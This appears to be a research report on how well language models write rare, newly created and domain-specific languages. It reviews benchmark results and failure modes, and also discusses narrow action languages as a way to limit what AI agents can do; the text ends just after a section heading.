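# How well language models use unfamiliar or low-resource domain-specific languages

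## What a domain-specific language is and why agents are given one

A domain-specific language (DSL) is a programming or command language for one kind of task. The best-known one is SQL, which people and programs use to query databases. The line `SELECT name FROM customers WHERE city = 'Leeds'` fetches the names of all customers in Leeds, and whoever writes it doesn't have to specify how the database searches for them. A general-purpose language, such as Python or Java, can express any program, including this search, but the programmer has to spell out more of the steps.

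Many DSLs hardly look like programming. Services such as GitHub Actions and CircleCI rebuild and test a software project when a developer changes its code, following a configuration file that lists the jobs, their order and the machines that run them. Some robots run on behavior trees, which are files in which the leaves are actions, such as grasping or lifting, and the branching points determine which action runs next. A "sequence" runs its branches in order until one fails, while a "selector" tries them in order until one succeeds. If a developer mistakenly puts "grasp" and "lift" under a selector, the robot stops after a successful grasp and never lifts the object.

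According to Mernik, Heering and Sloane in *When and How to Develop Domain-Specific Languages*, these languages offer large gains in expressiveness and ease of use within their domain, but developing one requires both domain knowledge and skill in language design, and few people have both. Companies still develop them when they save enough work. At BMW's financial services arm, developers declare a loan product as an `entity` with a short list of attributes, and a generator expands the declaration into Java and TypeScript, including the constants, constructors and accessor methods that developers would otherwise type out. Chand, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Leveraging LLMs for Multi-File DSL Code Generation*, tested language models on this in-house language and had to build their training and test examples by hand because no public ones existed.

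### How much of a language a model has seen

A large language model writes code the same way it writes prose, one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. The model assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary, the surrounding software picks one and appends it to the text, and the process repeats. The probabilities reflect patterns in the training data and in the prompt. Generation uses no grammar or compiler unless someone adds one. After `SELECT name FROM`, a table name is very likely because that pattern is extremely common in the training data. For a language absent from the training data, the model can rely only on the prompt and whatever carries over from languages that look similar.

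Researchers therefore sort languages by how much public code exists in them. In *No Resource, No Benchmarks, No Problem?*, Giagnorio, Martin-Lopez and Bavota (2026) counted the repositories, or code projects, on GitHub in July 2025. The high-resource languages included Python, with 21.5 million repositories, and Java, with 18.7 million. The low-resource languages ranged from R, with 981,000, down to Racket, with 22,200. Two recent languages, Gleam with 2,900 and MoonBit with 400, represented the no-resource class, which covers languages almost absent from a model's training data. The boundaries between classes are a matter of convention. R has 44 times as many repositories as Racket but is in the same class, and some researchers also count Rust, which has 3.5 million developers, as low-resource.

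"No-resource" also covers both rare public languages and languages that are new or private. Gleam and MoonBit are public languages with manuals, compilers and a growing number of programs. Before March 2024, GitHub held only 560 Gleam repositories and 7 MoonBit ones, so a model whose training data end there was trained on almost nothing from either language, while a later model will have been trained on more. Whether a language counts as no-resource therefore depends on the model. A language that an engineer defined this morning for a single agent is in no model's training data, and neither is a company's private format, unless the owner trains a model on it. Models learn a little about a rare language from their training data, though some of it is out of date or mixed up with a similar language. They learn nothing about a newly defined language this way, but its designer can still change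 it.

Whether a language is domain-specific is separate from how rare it is. Racket is a general-purpose language with little public code, while SQL is a DSL with a great deal of it. Build configuration formats also vary widely in how common they are. In *AI agents know the popular DSLs. Here's how to teach them yours*, Steyert-Woods (2026), an engineer at CircleCI, writes that a model mostly gets GitHub Actions right from memory, that CircleCI's format is far less common in training data, and that a company's internal deployment format is probably missing altogether. *DSL-Bench* (Zhou, Ye and colleagues, 2026) adds that a DSL differs from a general-purpose language with few examples because the concepts of the domain and the rules of its tools are part of the notation. More data about the notation alone would therefore not teach a model, for example, how an analog circuit behaves.

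For the widest review of the field, *A Survey on LLM-based Code Generation for Low-Resource and Domain-Specific Programming Languages*, Joel, Wu and Fard (2024) screened over 27,000 publications from January 2020 to mid-May 2024. They kept 111 on code generation by models of roughly a billion parameters or more. Of these, 51 covered low-resource languages, 59 covered DSLs and one covered both. A 2025 revision added five papers from major conferences. The survey excludes SQL because it already has a large literature and its own surveys, so the findings concern less-studied languages. Joel, Wu and Fard found no standard benchmark for several of these. The survey's age also matters, because most of its papers use models that are now several generations old, such as GPT-4 and the Llama family.

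### A toy action language and three levels of correctness

An AI agent is a language model connected to software that carries out the actions the model writes. The software returns the result of each action, and the model then writes the next one. The notation for these actions is the agent's action language, and it can be very small. For example, if an office assistant is allowed only to send a user's files to colleagues and move them between folders, its whole language can be defined in three lines.

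```
action ::= "SEND" file "TO" person | "MOVE" file "TO" folder
file   ::= "report.pdf" | "budget.xlsx"
person ::= "ana" | "ben"      folder ::= "archive" | "drafts"
```

This way of writing a grammar is called Backus-Naur form. The sign `::=` means "consists of", the bar means "or", and words in quotation marks appear exactly as written. The language has eight sentences, from `SEND report.pdf TO ana` to `MOVE budget.xlsx TO drafts`. A real assistant would take the names from the user's files, colleagues and folders, but the two patterns would stay the same.

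Suppose the user asks the assistant to send the budget to Ben. The lowest level of correctness is that the output parses, meaning that it obeys the grammar. `EMAIL budget.xlsx TO ben` does not parse because the grammar has no `EMAIL` verb, and `SEND budget.xlsx TO archive` does not parse because only a person can follow `TO` in a `SEND` command. Next, the output has to run. `SEND budget.xlsx TO ben` parses but fails if the file no longer exists. Finally, the output has to do what the user asked, which is called functional correctness. `SEND report.pdf TO ben` parses and runs but sends Ben the wrong file.

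*Grammar Prompting for Domain-Specific Language Generation with Large Language Models* (2023) describes a domain-specific language formally. If Σ* is the set of all possible strings of characters, L(G) is the set of strings that a grammar G allows, and D is the set of valid programs in the language, then D ⊆ L(G) ⊆ Σ*. The programs that fulfil a particular request form a smaller set inside D. Grammar-constrained decoding, which blocks ungrammatical tokens while the model writes, keeps the output inside L(G) but does not guarantee that the program is valid or fulfils the request.

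Real DSLs show the same separation. Steyert-Woods describes agents that write plausible CircleCI files with a misspelled parameter or an invalid machine type, errors they discover only when the build fails minutes later. Some errors are easy to miss, such as writing `off` without quotes, which such a file treats as the truth value "false" instead of the word. Zhou and colleagues tested seven models, none of them at the frontier, on 18 DSLs. On average, 31% of the outputs passed the syntax check and 12% did the task. Their syntax check covers more than parsing, though. For Cypher, a query language for databases that store networks of connections, an output must run on a real database to pass. Published syntax rates often combine the first two levels in this way.

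The usual measure of functional correctness is pass@1, the share of tasks that a model solves with a single attempt that passes all the tests. If a researcher draws *n* attempts at a task and *c* of them pass, the task scores *c*/*n*, and pass@1 is the average of those scores over all tasks. The looser pass@k counts a task as solved when at least one of *k* attempts passes. This suits a programmer who can run several drafts and keep one that works, but it suits an agent much less, because a later success does not undo the effects of earlier failures, such as emails sent by incorrect `SEND` commands.

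Tests are not always available. The BMW files only serve as input for a generator, so Chand and colleagues also ran outputs through the existing generator and asked senior developers to judge them. Joel and colleagues list dozens of measures that researchers devised for particular languages, including schema checks for Ansible, a language for configuring servers, and the power, speed and area of the chip described by Verilog code. Because the measures differ, scores in different DSLs are often hard to compare.

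### Why builders narrow an agent's actions

Models are fluent in Python and in commands for the shell, the text interface to an operating system, but either one lets an agent do much more than its task requires. OWASP's *LLM06:2025 Excessive Agency*, an entry in a software-security group's list of risks for systems built on language models, gives the example of an agent that has to write some output to a file. A tool that runs shell commands can do this, but it can also run any other shell command. A tool that only writes files leaves far less room for damage, and OWASP recommends such narrow tools over open-ended ones wherever possible. Even without a malicious model, damage can result from a badly worded prompt or an instruction that an attacker has planted in an incoming email. Excessive agency ranks third in the 2026 edition of the list, according to SC Media's *OWASP updates top 10 security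 risks for LLM applications*.

In the toy language, the assistant cannot delete a file because the language has no way to express that action. Microsoft researchers applied the same principle to Office in ODSL, a language developed mainly for PowerPoint and described in *Natural Language Commanding via Program Synthesis* (Gandhi, Nguyen and colleagues, 2023). ODSL has four main kinds of statement: select, insert, format and delete. The researchers left out every operation that the user could not reverse with a simple undo, and anything like `close_file()`. The interpreter checks the type of each value before running a program, so it can reject many bad programs before they change anything. A program that failed halfway might leave an image pasted over the text. The small vocabulary also lets the interpreter correct mistakes, for example by replacing `insert_picture`, which does not exist,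 with `insert_images`.

Permission rules become simpler too. "The budget may go only to Ana" is a comparison of two fields in a `SEND` command. For a Python script the same rule requires an analysis of every way in which the program might assemble a file name or an address, and no procedure can settle that for all possible programs. Girrens and Wang (2026), in *SPA*, built a planning language around this difference. Their agent writes a complete plan before any tool runs, using six kinds of step:

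- retrieve a stored result
- call a tool
- pass untrusted text to an isolated model
- display something to the user
- branch on a condition
- loop over a collection

The arguments may contain variables and fixed values, but not arithmetic or user-defined functions, so the source of every value is visible in the text of the plan. A checker can trace an account number from a stranger's invoice to a payment and reject the plan before any money is sent.

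A grammar alone cannot determine whether an agent's action is permitted. *LEANGUARD* (2026), a system that checks agents' actions against formal policies, treats permission separately from well-formedness because permission may depend on the state of an order, earlier actions or a prior authorization. For example, `SEND budget.xlsx TO ben` is the same command before and after Ben loses his clearance. A narrow language makes the command easy to inspect, but another component still has to check whether the action is permitted.

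Builders can also leave the language broad and restrict the account the agent uses. In OWASP's example, a shopping assistant's database login can only read the products table, so the agent can write any SQL, but the database rejects any query that needs more access. OWASP recommends such limits alongside narrow tools. These limits let the model use a language it writes well, but they only work if the underlying system's permissions are fine-grained enough to express the rule.

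Models may be worse at using narrow languages. Gandhi and colleagues warned in 2023 that a model is more likely to write unsupported statements, type errors or programs that mean the wrong thing in a language missing from its training data. According to a post on kirancodes.me, if models already do badly in low-resource languages with millions of users, then creating a new DSL means its users lose the help of a model, in addition to the work of building the language. On the hardest tasks that Giagnorio and colleagues gave to four models from 2024 and 2025, pass@1 was 59–89% in Python and Java but 0–1% in Gleam and MoonBit.

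Yet some designers choose small languages partly to help the model avoid mistakes. Gandhi and colleagues found that models writing general-purpose code for Office tended to forget import statements and invent function names. A language with only one way of doing each thing leaves less room for such errors. *DSLs Enable Reliable Use of LLMs* (2026) argues more generally that a DSL gives a model clear boundaries from the start.

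These positions conflict less than they seem to. Gleam and MoonBit are full general-purpose languages, and the models that scored near zero had no documentation in the prompt. The grammar of the toy language, with its SEND and MOVE commands, fits in three lines of a prompt, and a current model should need little more to use it. But the language has no way to list files, compare dates or loop, all of which are required for "Send Ben everything I changed since Friday". An agent can therefore lose capability either because the model writes the language badly or because the language cannot express what the task needs, and fixing the first problem does not fix the second.

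This report examines how much worse models perform when they move from familiar code to a rare or newly defined language. It also covers which remedies reduce that loss, among documentation in the prompt, grammar constraints, compiler feedback, using a familiar language as an intermediate step, and further training. Finally, it considers how much of the loss remains, even with the best remedies, for an agent that must act through a narrow language.

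## How much worse models write rare and new languages

Giving a model the same problems, with the same tests, in every language is a more reliable way to measure how much worse it writes a rare language than Python than comparing scores from separate benchmarks. If a model passes 80% of the tasks in a Python benchmark and 40% in a Racket one, the Racket tasks may simply be harder.

### The same problems in every language

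*MultiPL-E* (Cassano, Gouwar and colleagues, 2022) translates existing sets of Python exercises, including the 164 hand-written problems in HumanEval, into 18 other languages. For each problem, the model receives the first line of a function, with its name and arguments, and a comment describing what the function should do. The model writes the rest, and hidden tests check it. Because the model supplies the solution, the researchers only had to translate the first line, the comment, the tests and any type declarations. A converter of about 200 lines of code per language was enough for this, whereas translating complete solutions would have been a huge job. The converters also adapt the wording of the comments. For instance, "return True" becomes "return 1" in the Perl version because Perl has no Boolean values.

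The first results showed that rarity explains only part of the gap. OpenAI's Codex solved 46% of the HumanEval problems in Python and did about as well in JavaScript, C++, Scala and TypeScript. It generally did worse in rarer languages, but Lua, which accounted for 0.2% of activity on GitHub, was its ninth-best.

A gap of two or three points between two languages means little, because it may come from the translation. Cassano and colleagues had added lines naming the function's arguments to the Perl prompts, and when they removed those lines, Codex's score fell by 8 points. Switching to a different comment style raised scores by 1.9 points in Racket and lowered them by 3.1 in PHP.

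The method also works only for languages that can express the problems. Cassano and colleagues left out SQL because it has no natural counterparts to Python's data types, and the toy language of `SEND` and `MOVE` commands could not express any HumanEval problem. The best-controlled figures therefore come from general-purpose languages. Tests of DSLs are harder to interpret because a low score may also reflect a lack of domain knowledge, as Cheng, Liu and colleagues point out in *Can LLM Coding Assistants Support Emerging Programming Languages?* (2026).

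Another weakness of HumanEval is that its Python solutions have been public for years, so a model may have memorised some of them. That would inflate the Python score and exaggerate the gap. To reduce this risk, Ivanova, Zadorozhny and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-LCB*, used programming-contest problems published between February and May 2025. The programs read and print plain text, so the same test files work in all twelve languages. The researchers tested 24 openly available models ten times each, but only in popular languages.

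The gaps were still large, and they varied from model to model. OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B scored 71% in both Python and Rust but 54% in Scala. Alibaba's Qwen3-235B scored 74% in Python and 48% in Rust when it reasoned before answering. The version that answers directly scored 44% in Python and only 20% in TypeScript, one of the most widely used languages. Scores can therefore differ by 20 points or more between two languages that both have plenty of public code, so a similar drop in a rare language is not necessarily caused by its rarity.

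### From Python to MoonBit

Giagnorio and colleagues applied the design to nine languages: Python and Java, five low-resource languages including R and Racket, and the two no-resource languages, Gleam and MoonBit. They used 154 problems from HumanEval and 355 from MBPP, another set of short Python exercises.

Many of those problems are easy, so the researchers also built a harder set, McEval-Hard, from an existing benchmark called McEval. McEval covers 40 languages but can't be used to compare them because each language has different tasks. The researchers collected the hardest tasks from all 40 languages, removed duplicates, tasks without tests and tasks tied to one language, and translated the remaining 227 into all nine languages.

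ChatGPT drafted the Gleam and MoonBit versions, and the researchers corrected them by hand. The tests needed major fixes because ChatGPT was unfamiliar with the languages. Gleam's creator also checked a random sample of 50 problems and suggested mostly stylistic changes.

OpenAI's GPT-4o and o3-mini and two 32-billion-parameter Qwen models then attempted every problem in every language ten times, producing almost 265,000 programs. The prompt contained only the task description and the first line of the function, with no documentation or examples. The table gives pass@1 in percent for the two OpenAI models, with languages ordered by number of GitHub repositories.

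| Language | GPT-4o, HumanEval | GPT-4o, McEval-Hard | o3-mini, McEval-Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Python | 91 | 78 | 89 |
| Java | 84 | 59 | 86 |
| R | 64 | 55 | 80 |
| Lua | 82 | 65 | 69 |
| Haskell | 64 | 54 | 84 |
| Julia | 72 | 52 | 73 |
| Racket | 60 | 32 | 52 |
| Gleam | 8 | 1 | 0 |
| MoonBit | 13 | 1 | 1 |

Averaged over all models and problem sets, pass@1 was 79% in the high-resource languages, 62% in the low-resource ones and 9% in Gleam and MoonBit. On HumanEval, GPT-4o scored two thirds as high in Racket as in Python, although Racket has about a thousandth as many repositories. In Gleam, it scored only a small fraction of its Python score. A modest amount of public code seems to be enough for a model to become usable in a language, though not fluent.

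Within the low-resource group, the number of repositories in a language is a poor predictor of how well models write it. R had nearly twice as many repositories as Lua, but the models did better in Lua in every combination of model and problem set except o3-mini on McEval-Hard, or 11 of 12. Giagnorio and colleagues suggest that Lua benefits from its similarity to Python. Gleam had far more repositories than MoonBit, but all four models did better in MoonBit on HumanEval. Results in Haskell varied widely between models. On McEval-Hard, o3-mini solved 84% of the Haskell tasks and Qwen 3 solved 27%.

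Some of the successes in the new languages required no knowledge of them. One MBPP task asks for the volume of a cube. The prompt contains the MoonBit line `fn volume_cube(l: Int) -> Int`, and a correct answer is `return l * l * l;`, which would also be valid in Java or Rust. Scores on such easy tasks therefore overstate how well a model can write the language. On McEval-Hard, where fewer answers carry over directly from other languages, the successes almost disappeared.

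The types of failure also differed. In the high- and low-resource languages, syntax errors usually made up less than 10% of failures, although in Java they made up about 30%. Most failed programs there parsed but crashed or gave wrong answers. Syntax errors accounted for about two thirds of GPT-4o's failures in Gleam and MoonBit, and up to 90% of o3-mini's failures in Gleam. A program that does not parse never reaches its tests, so these figures don't show how many of the algorithms were correct. Any remedy still has to start with syntax. Examples or documentation in the prompt improved these scores, and further training improved them more.

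### Models from late 2025 and 2026

The four models in that experiment date from 2024 and early 2025, and models have improved a great deal since. For languages with at least some public code, the gap has narrowed. The blog post *aoc 2025 llm benchmark recap*, written with AI help in February 2026, reports a small test of ten models. They worked as coding agents on the same ten puzzle parts from Advent of Code, an annual series of programming puzzles, in 12 languages. Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 solved every part in every language on the first try, including Haskell and Racket. The other models still did better in familiar languages. All ten models had perfect scores in Python and Ruby, but only six did in Racket and four in OCaml. The test shows that the best models no longer struggle with short tasks in languages like Racket. It can't measure the remaining gap precisely, because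 it was run once, with few puzzles, and the prompt included a syntax guide for ReScript, the language that had given the models the most trouble.

Models can do very badly in new languages. Cheng and colleagues tested six large models on Cangjie, a general-purpose language that appeared in 2024 for writing apps for Huawei's HarmonyOS. The researchers translated by hand all 164 HumanEval problems and 84 tasks that ask for a complete class, which combines data with the functions that work on it. Without help, GPT-5 passed 6.7% of the HumanEval problems and 4.8% of all 248 tasks. The best model, Kimi-K2 from the Chinese company Moonshot, passed 15.3% of all the tasks, and the other four passed 2–3%.

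Almost all the failures occurred before any test could run. Only 13 of GPT-5's 248 programs compiled, and 12 of those passed every test. Across the six models, 84% of the failures came from syntax borrowed from other languages, such as Python's `for i in range(n)`, which the Cangjie compiler rejects. Faulty algorithms were rarely the visible cause. GPT-5 is a much stronger programmer than GPT-4o, but its score in Cangjie was no better than GPT-4o's in Gleam. The languages differ, so this comparison doesn't measure progress, but it shows that greater general ability had not removed the problem. Each model made only one attempt per task, so differences of a few points between models are uncertain.

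Models can do better when they can look things up and try again. *SWE-AGI* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested agents on building complete pieces of software in MoonBit, such as a decoder for zip files or a parser for the C language. Each of the 22 tasks required 1,000 to 10,000 lines of code. The agents had the relevant written standard, the MoonBit compiler and a tenth of the tests. They could submit their work repeatedly and learn each time whether it passed the hidden tests. OpenAI's GPT-5.3-codex completed 19 tasks and Claude Opus 4.6 completed 15. Most of the weaker models tested solved at most two of the six easiest tasks.

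Agents can now build large programs in MoonBit, a language in which GPT-4o and o3-mini solved about one in a hundred hard exercises. The two results aren't directly comparable, because Giagnorio and colleagues asked for a single attempt from memory, while Zhang and colleagues allowed hours of work with a compiler. The amount of public MoonBit code had also grown between the two studies. Because the agents did not do the same tasks in Python, the second study doesn't show how much harder MoonBit made them. It does show that a low one-shot score doesn't limit what an agent can achieve in a new language.

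### Languages that are difficult by design

Sharma and Chopra (2026), in *EsoLang-Bench*, went to an extreme. They tested models on five esoteric languages, which people designed as puzzles, jokes or experiments:

- Brainfuck has eight one-character commands, which move along a row of memory cells and change their contents.
- A Befunge-98 program fills a two-dimensional grid, and execution can travel through it in four directions.
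- In Whitespace only spaces, tabs and line breaks have any meaning.
- Unlambda has no variables, and its programs consist entirely of functions applied to other functions.
- A Shakespeare program is a play in which the dialogue performs the computation.

All five can in principle express any computation, so any problem that can be solved in Python can be solved in each of them. They are also rare. In May 2026, GitHub had about 685,000 repositories labeled with the topic Python, 2,028 with Brainfuck and 11 with Shakespeare.

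The benchmark has 80 problems in four levels of difficulty, from printing "Hello World" to classic algorithm exercises. A program gets credit only if it passes all six of its tests. Unlike in the Gleam and Cangjie tests above, the prompt always included the language's complete instruction set, worked examples and advice on common mistakes. This documentation was enough for one of the researchers, who used it with an interpreter to write correct solutions to most of the problems.

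GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro solved all 80 problems in both Python and JavaScript, and Kimi K2.5 and Qwen3-235B solved 79. The best result by these four models or o4-mini in any of the five esoteric languages was 11%, from GPT-5.4, which solved nine problems in Befunge-98. No model solved a problem above the easiest level in any esoteric language, and none solved any problem in Whitespace.

Sharma and Chopra tried five ways of prompting. The simplest supplied only the documentation and the problem. Another added three solved examples, which they report raised scores by 0.8 points on average, a difference that chance could easily produce. The published results for individual models suggest an even smaller gain. The five models solved 26 of 2,000 combinations of model, problem and language without examples, and 31 with them.

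The remaining three methods let the model revise its program up to five times. The simplest showed the model the interpreter's output for each test, including any error message, before it tried again. This worked best, but solved fewer than 50 of the 2,000 combinations. Adding a second call to the model as a critic didn't help, and neither did planning the algorithm in ordinary pseudocode first. More tries per problem also made little difference. GPT-5.4 solved 8.8% of the Befunge-98 problems at least once in eight tries, compared with 5% in a single try. Agents that wrote the esoteric code through a familiar language later solved many of these problems, so the scores reflect these prompting methods rather than a fixed limit of the models.

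### Rarity or difficulty?

Rarity alone cannot explain the 89-point gap between Python and Befunge-98, because the esoteric languages are hard to write even with perfect knowledge of them. One of the problems at the easiest level is to read two integers and print their sum, which takes one line in Python. A Brainfuck program reads its input one character at a time, so it has to turn the digits into numbers and the result back into digits. A memory cell holds only 256 different values, but one of the tests adds 999 and 1, so the program has to spread the number over several cells and carry between them. It also has to handle negative numbers, which appear in other tests.

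In an appendix, Sharma and Chopra argue that difficulty cannot be the main cause of the low scores. Language models have won medals at the International Mathematical Olympiad and improved on long-standing results in algorithm design, so hard problems do not generally reduce their scores to single digits. Models also do well in Rust and other less common but ordinary languages. When researchers made the problems in a mathematical reasoning test steadily deeper, performance fell gradually, whereas in the esoteric languages it dropped straight to zero above the easiest level.

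These comparisons are weaker than they seem. The olympiad results show that models can solve hard problems in a familiar notation, but that is little evidence of how well they can express easy problems in an awkward one. Rust is both more common and more convenient than Brainfuck, so comparing the two can't separate the effect of scarce training data from the effect of awkward syntax. The paper's main text even ranks the deliberately exotic syntax above the lack of training data as a reason the benchmark is hard.

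Results across the five languages do not settle whether scarcity explains the failures. GPT-5.4's Brainfuck and Befunge-98 programs mostly ran but often gave wrong answers, while 70–100% of its Whitespace, Unlambda and Shakespeare programs failed before execution began. Sharma and Chopra link this difference to scarcity and put Befunge-98 among the better-represented languages. But they counted 86 repositories for Befunge-98 and 125 for Whitespace, and models did best in Befunge-98 and failed completely in Whitespace. The Whitespace failures are more likely due to its ban on visible text. Even when told to write nothing visible, the models added code markers, English introductions or visible characters in the program itself.

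Sharma and Chopra acknowledge that their evidence cannot prove the cause. They write that proving it would require inventing small languages of equal complexity and varying how much of each one a model sees in training. Until someone does this, the closest thing to a control is a language that is new but otherwise ordinary, such as Gleam, MoonBit or Cangjie. Models' very low scores in these languages show that rarity is enough to make a model fail when it works from memory.

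Documentation also helps models much more in languages like Cangjie than in esoteric ones. A syntax guide of about 2,000 tokens raised GPT-5's overall score in Cangjie from 5% to 50%, while the models in Sharma and Chopra's tests had full documentation for esoteric languages from the start and still solved almost nothing. The tasks were not the same, but a contrast this large suggests that much of the difficulty that remains with documentation comes from the design of the esoteric languages. A new action language will be unfamiliar to existing models, but its designer can avoid making it as awkward as Brainfuck.

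## Why models fail in languages they have seldom seen

A model with little knowledge of a language can still write fluent-looking programs in it, because it fills the gaps with whatever the prompt and its training make likely. A parser or compiler catches some of these mistakes. Others leave a program that runs but gives a wrong answer, so only a test or a careful reader will find them.

### Borrowed syntax

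When a model hasn't learned how a rare language expresses something, it often writes the form that a similar, familiar language uses. This works as long as the two languages agree. The exercise on the volume of a cube shows both outcomes:

```
fn volume_cube(l: Int) -> Int { return l * l * l; }       // MoonBit: accepted
pub fn volume_cube(l: Int) -> Int { return l * l * l; }   // Gleam: rejected
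pub fn volume_cube(l: Int) -> Int { l * l * l }           // Gleam: accepted
```

A model that writes a function body as it would in Rust or Java gets it right in MoonBit, but the Gleam compiler rejects the same body because Gleam has no `return` statement. A Gleam function returns the value of its last expression. Giagnorio and colleagues note that the MoonBit function headers supplied in the prompt look much like Rust's, and they suggest that models solved the trivial MoonBit tasks using what they knew of similar languages.

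The harm from borrowing is better documented than the benefit. Borrowed syntax caused most of the failures that Cheng and colleagues found in Cangjie. Giagnorio and colleagues suggest that borrowing likely explains the successes, but they did not test this. A direct test would need two new languages that differ only in how closely they resemble a familiar one.

Most forms borrowed from another language cause a syntax error, but some words exist in both languages and mean different things. A Python list is called an `Array` in MoonBit, and a Python array is called a `FixedArray`. Giagnorio and colleagues had to change these words in the task descriptions. A model that uses "array" in the Python sense will write a real MoonBit type, but the wrong one. MoonBit checks types before running a program, so the compiler will often catch the mismatch, but the error may go undetected in a language without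 such checks.

### Invented names

A program can follow the grammar perfectly and still use a function, column or option that does not exist. Suppose the `customers` table has a column called `name`, and a model writes:

```
SELECT full_name FROM customers
```

A query that names a nonexistent column can be correct SQL, but the database will reject it. A model made the same kind of mistake when it wrote `insert_picture`, which Microsoft's Office interpreter had to replace with `insert_images`. Names are harder to infer than syntax. A few examples can reveal the pattern of a command, but the pattern does not determine whether the designer chose `picture`, `image` or `images`, so the model writes a name that would be plausible elsewhere.

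Invented names usually cause a visible error, though sometimes a late one, as with the CircleCI options that fail only when the build runs. Occasionally they cause no error. Depending on its settings, the database SQLite treats an unknown name in double quotes as text, so `SELECT "full_name" FROM customers` returns the words "full_name" once for every customer. A grammar that lists all the legal names can prevent such mistakes. The share of failures caused by invented names is unclear, because the evidence comes mainly from builders describing their own systems.

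### Familiar syntax with a changed meaning

In Python, `x[-1]` is the last element of a list, but in R it is everything except the first element. The expression runs in both languages, so a model that uses the Python meaning in R produces a wrong result without an error message.

Miceli-Barone, Barez and colleagues (2023), in *The Larger They Are, the Harder They Fail*, studied an extreme version of this problem. Python lets a programmer exchange the names of two built-in functions, for example the one that measures length and the one that prints:

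```
len, print = print, len
def show_size(items):
    len(print(items))
```

After the first line, `print` returns a length and `len` prints, so the odd-looking last line is correct. The researchers took 1,000 functions from GitHub and put a swap like this before each one. They then compared the probabilities that each model gave to the original function body, which was now wrong, and to the corrected one. Every model gave the wrong body a higher probability every time. In the GPT-3 family and Meta's OPT family, the gap was generally wider for larger models.

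Chat models did not report these probabilities, so the researchers showed them both versions and asked which was correct. Anthropic's Claude models chose correctly in 10–18% of cases, and GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 in fewer than 4%. Guessing would have been correct in about 50%. The models therefore followed the usual meaning of the names, even though the line directly above had changed it.

Whether such a mistake is visible depends on the functions involved. In the example, the usual `print(len(items))` would crash, because it now prints `items` and then tries to measure the length of `None`. If the program had exchanged `min` and `max` instead, `max(prices)` would return the lowest price without an error.

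In *Reasoning or Reciting?*, Wu, Qiu and colleagues (2023) told models to work in "ThonPy", an invented language identical to Python except that it counts positions from one instead of zero. For example, `"qrstu"[4]` gives `u` in Python and `t` in ThonPy. The models had to write HumanEval functions and predict the output of existing ones. The main comparison used only cases where counting from one changed the result, and the models did substantially worse in ThonPy than in Python.

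Simple questions like the one about `"qrstu"` checked whether the models had understood the rule. GPT-4 usually passed these checks across the study's eleven tasks, which also included chess and arithmetic, so misreading the instructions does not explain most of its drop in performance. Some other models failed the checks in programming. The arithmetic results suggest that a model's familiarity with a base matters more than the base's similarity to base 10. Models added better in bases 8 and 16, which are common in computing, than in bases 9 and 11, which are closer to 10.

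Tests of this kind may measure some other weakness. *Evidence from counterfactual tasks supports emergent analogical reasoning in large language models* (2024) attributes failures on letter puzzles with a scrambled alphabet to trouble with counting positions. That explains the ThonPy result less well, because finding a position in ordinary Python requires almost the same counting.

All these models are now old. Thimmaiah, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Lean on Priors, Not Programming Language Semantics*, tested eleven newer ones on a small C-like language. The prompt contained the program and a complete set of formal rules for running it, and the model had to predict the final value of every variable. In one version, the rules exchanged the meanings of familiar operators:

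```
a = 10;
b = 3;
ans = (a + b);
```

Here `+` means subtraction, so `ans` is 7. Another version kept the usual operations but replaced all the operators and keywords with letters from the ancient Caucasian Albanian script. The table shows the percentage of programs for which three reasoning models predicted every value correctly. The median length was 19 lines for the short programs and 794 for the long ones, which were randomly generated.

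| Model | Short, usual rules | Short, exchanged meanings | Short, new symbols | Long, usual rules | Long, exchanged meanings | Long, new symbols |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| QwQ 32B | 98 | 7 | 86 | 15 | 0 | 1 |
| GPT-5-mini | 100 | 79 | 99 | 55 | 17 | 23 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 99 | 98 | 100 | 69 | 39 | 47 |

Giving familiar symbols new meanings hurt the models' scores much more than using symbols they had hardly ever seen. DeepSeek-Qwen 32B, a reasoning model, fell from 95% to 3% when symbols swapped meanings, but only to 77% with new symbols. The models could read the formal rules, and most were almost always right when asked to match single rules to English descriptions. Asking non-reasoning models to reason step by step raised their scores under the usual rules, but they still scored below 10% with swapped meanings.

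Gemini's results on short programs show that this weakness is not universal, though the weakness reappeared in long programs. Thimmaiah and colleagues tested how models read code, not how they write it, but a model that reads `+` as addition when the rules give it another meaning will probably make the same mistake when writing.

A follow-up seems to contradict the main finding. *Predicting Program Exit Code with LLMs and Programming Language Semantics* (Marinov, Thimmaiah and colleagues, 2026) tested whether openly available models could tell if a program in the same language would run and, if not, which rule it broke. On short programs, the median drop in score was 32 points when symbols were replaced with new ones and 19 points when their meanings were exchanged.

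The difference between the tasks probably explains the reversal. The researchers planted five kinds of error, such as a `break` outside a loop or an undeclared variable. Swapping the operators changed the appearance of only one kind, division by zero. A sixth of the programs contained that error, so a model that missed only those would lose about 17 points, close to the median drop. The new symbols also replaced `break` and `continue`, and models found misplaced uses of these commands much harder to identify. Neither study included the strongest models of 2026, so it is unknown how much of the problem remains in them.

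### Symbols that split into awkward tokens

The tokenizer, the software that divides text into tokens, gives common strings, such as the operator `+`, a single token each, while a rare letter may take several. In the experiment by Thimmaiah and colleagues, replacing the operators and keywords with Caucasian Albanian letters increased the median short program from 81 tokens to 142, and the median long one from about 9,200 to 19,000. An unusual notation therefore takes more computation to process and leaves less room in the prompt.

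Splitting a symbol into several tokens does not seem to be the main cause of mistakes. When Thimmaiah and colleagues repeated the test with unusual symbols that each took up one token, GPT-4o-mini's score fell from 8.4% to 7.0%, or from 21.8% to 19.3% with step-by-step reasoning. It had scored 65% with ordinary operators and step-by-step reasoning, so it had plenty of room to improve if splitting had been the main problem. This result comes from only one fairly weak model, but Marinov and colleagues used single-token symbols throughout and still found large drops. In both experiments, the model more likely made mistakes because it had not learned how the symbol is used, however many tokens it takes.

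Whitespace raises a different problem, because its programs consist of long runs of the same characters. With S for a space, T for a tab and L for a line break, this program prints the letter A:

```
S S S T S S S S S T L     store 65, in binary 1000001
T L S S                   print it as a character
```

Sharma and Chopra checked whether tokenizers damage Whitespace programs. They found that current tokenizers have separate tokens for a space, a tab and a line break, and that a correct program came through unchanged, so the models could have written valid Whitespace. Tokenization might still cause errors, though this is a conjecture. Many tokenizers also have tokens for several spaces at once, so the five zeros in the example might be one token or five, and a model has to learn how many zeros each token contains. A miscount could make the program invalid or silently store a different number.

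### State that the notation does not name

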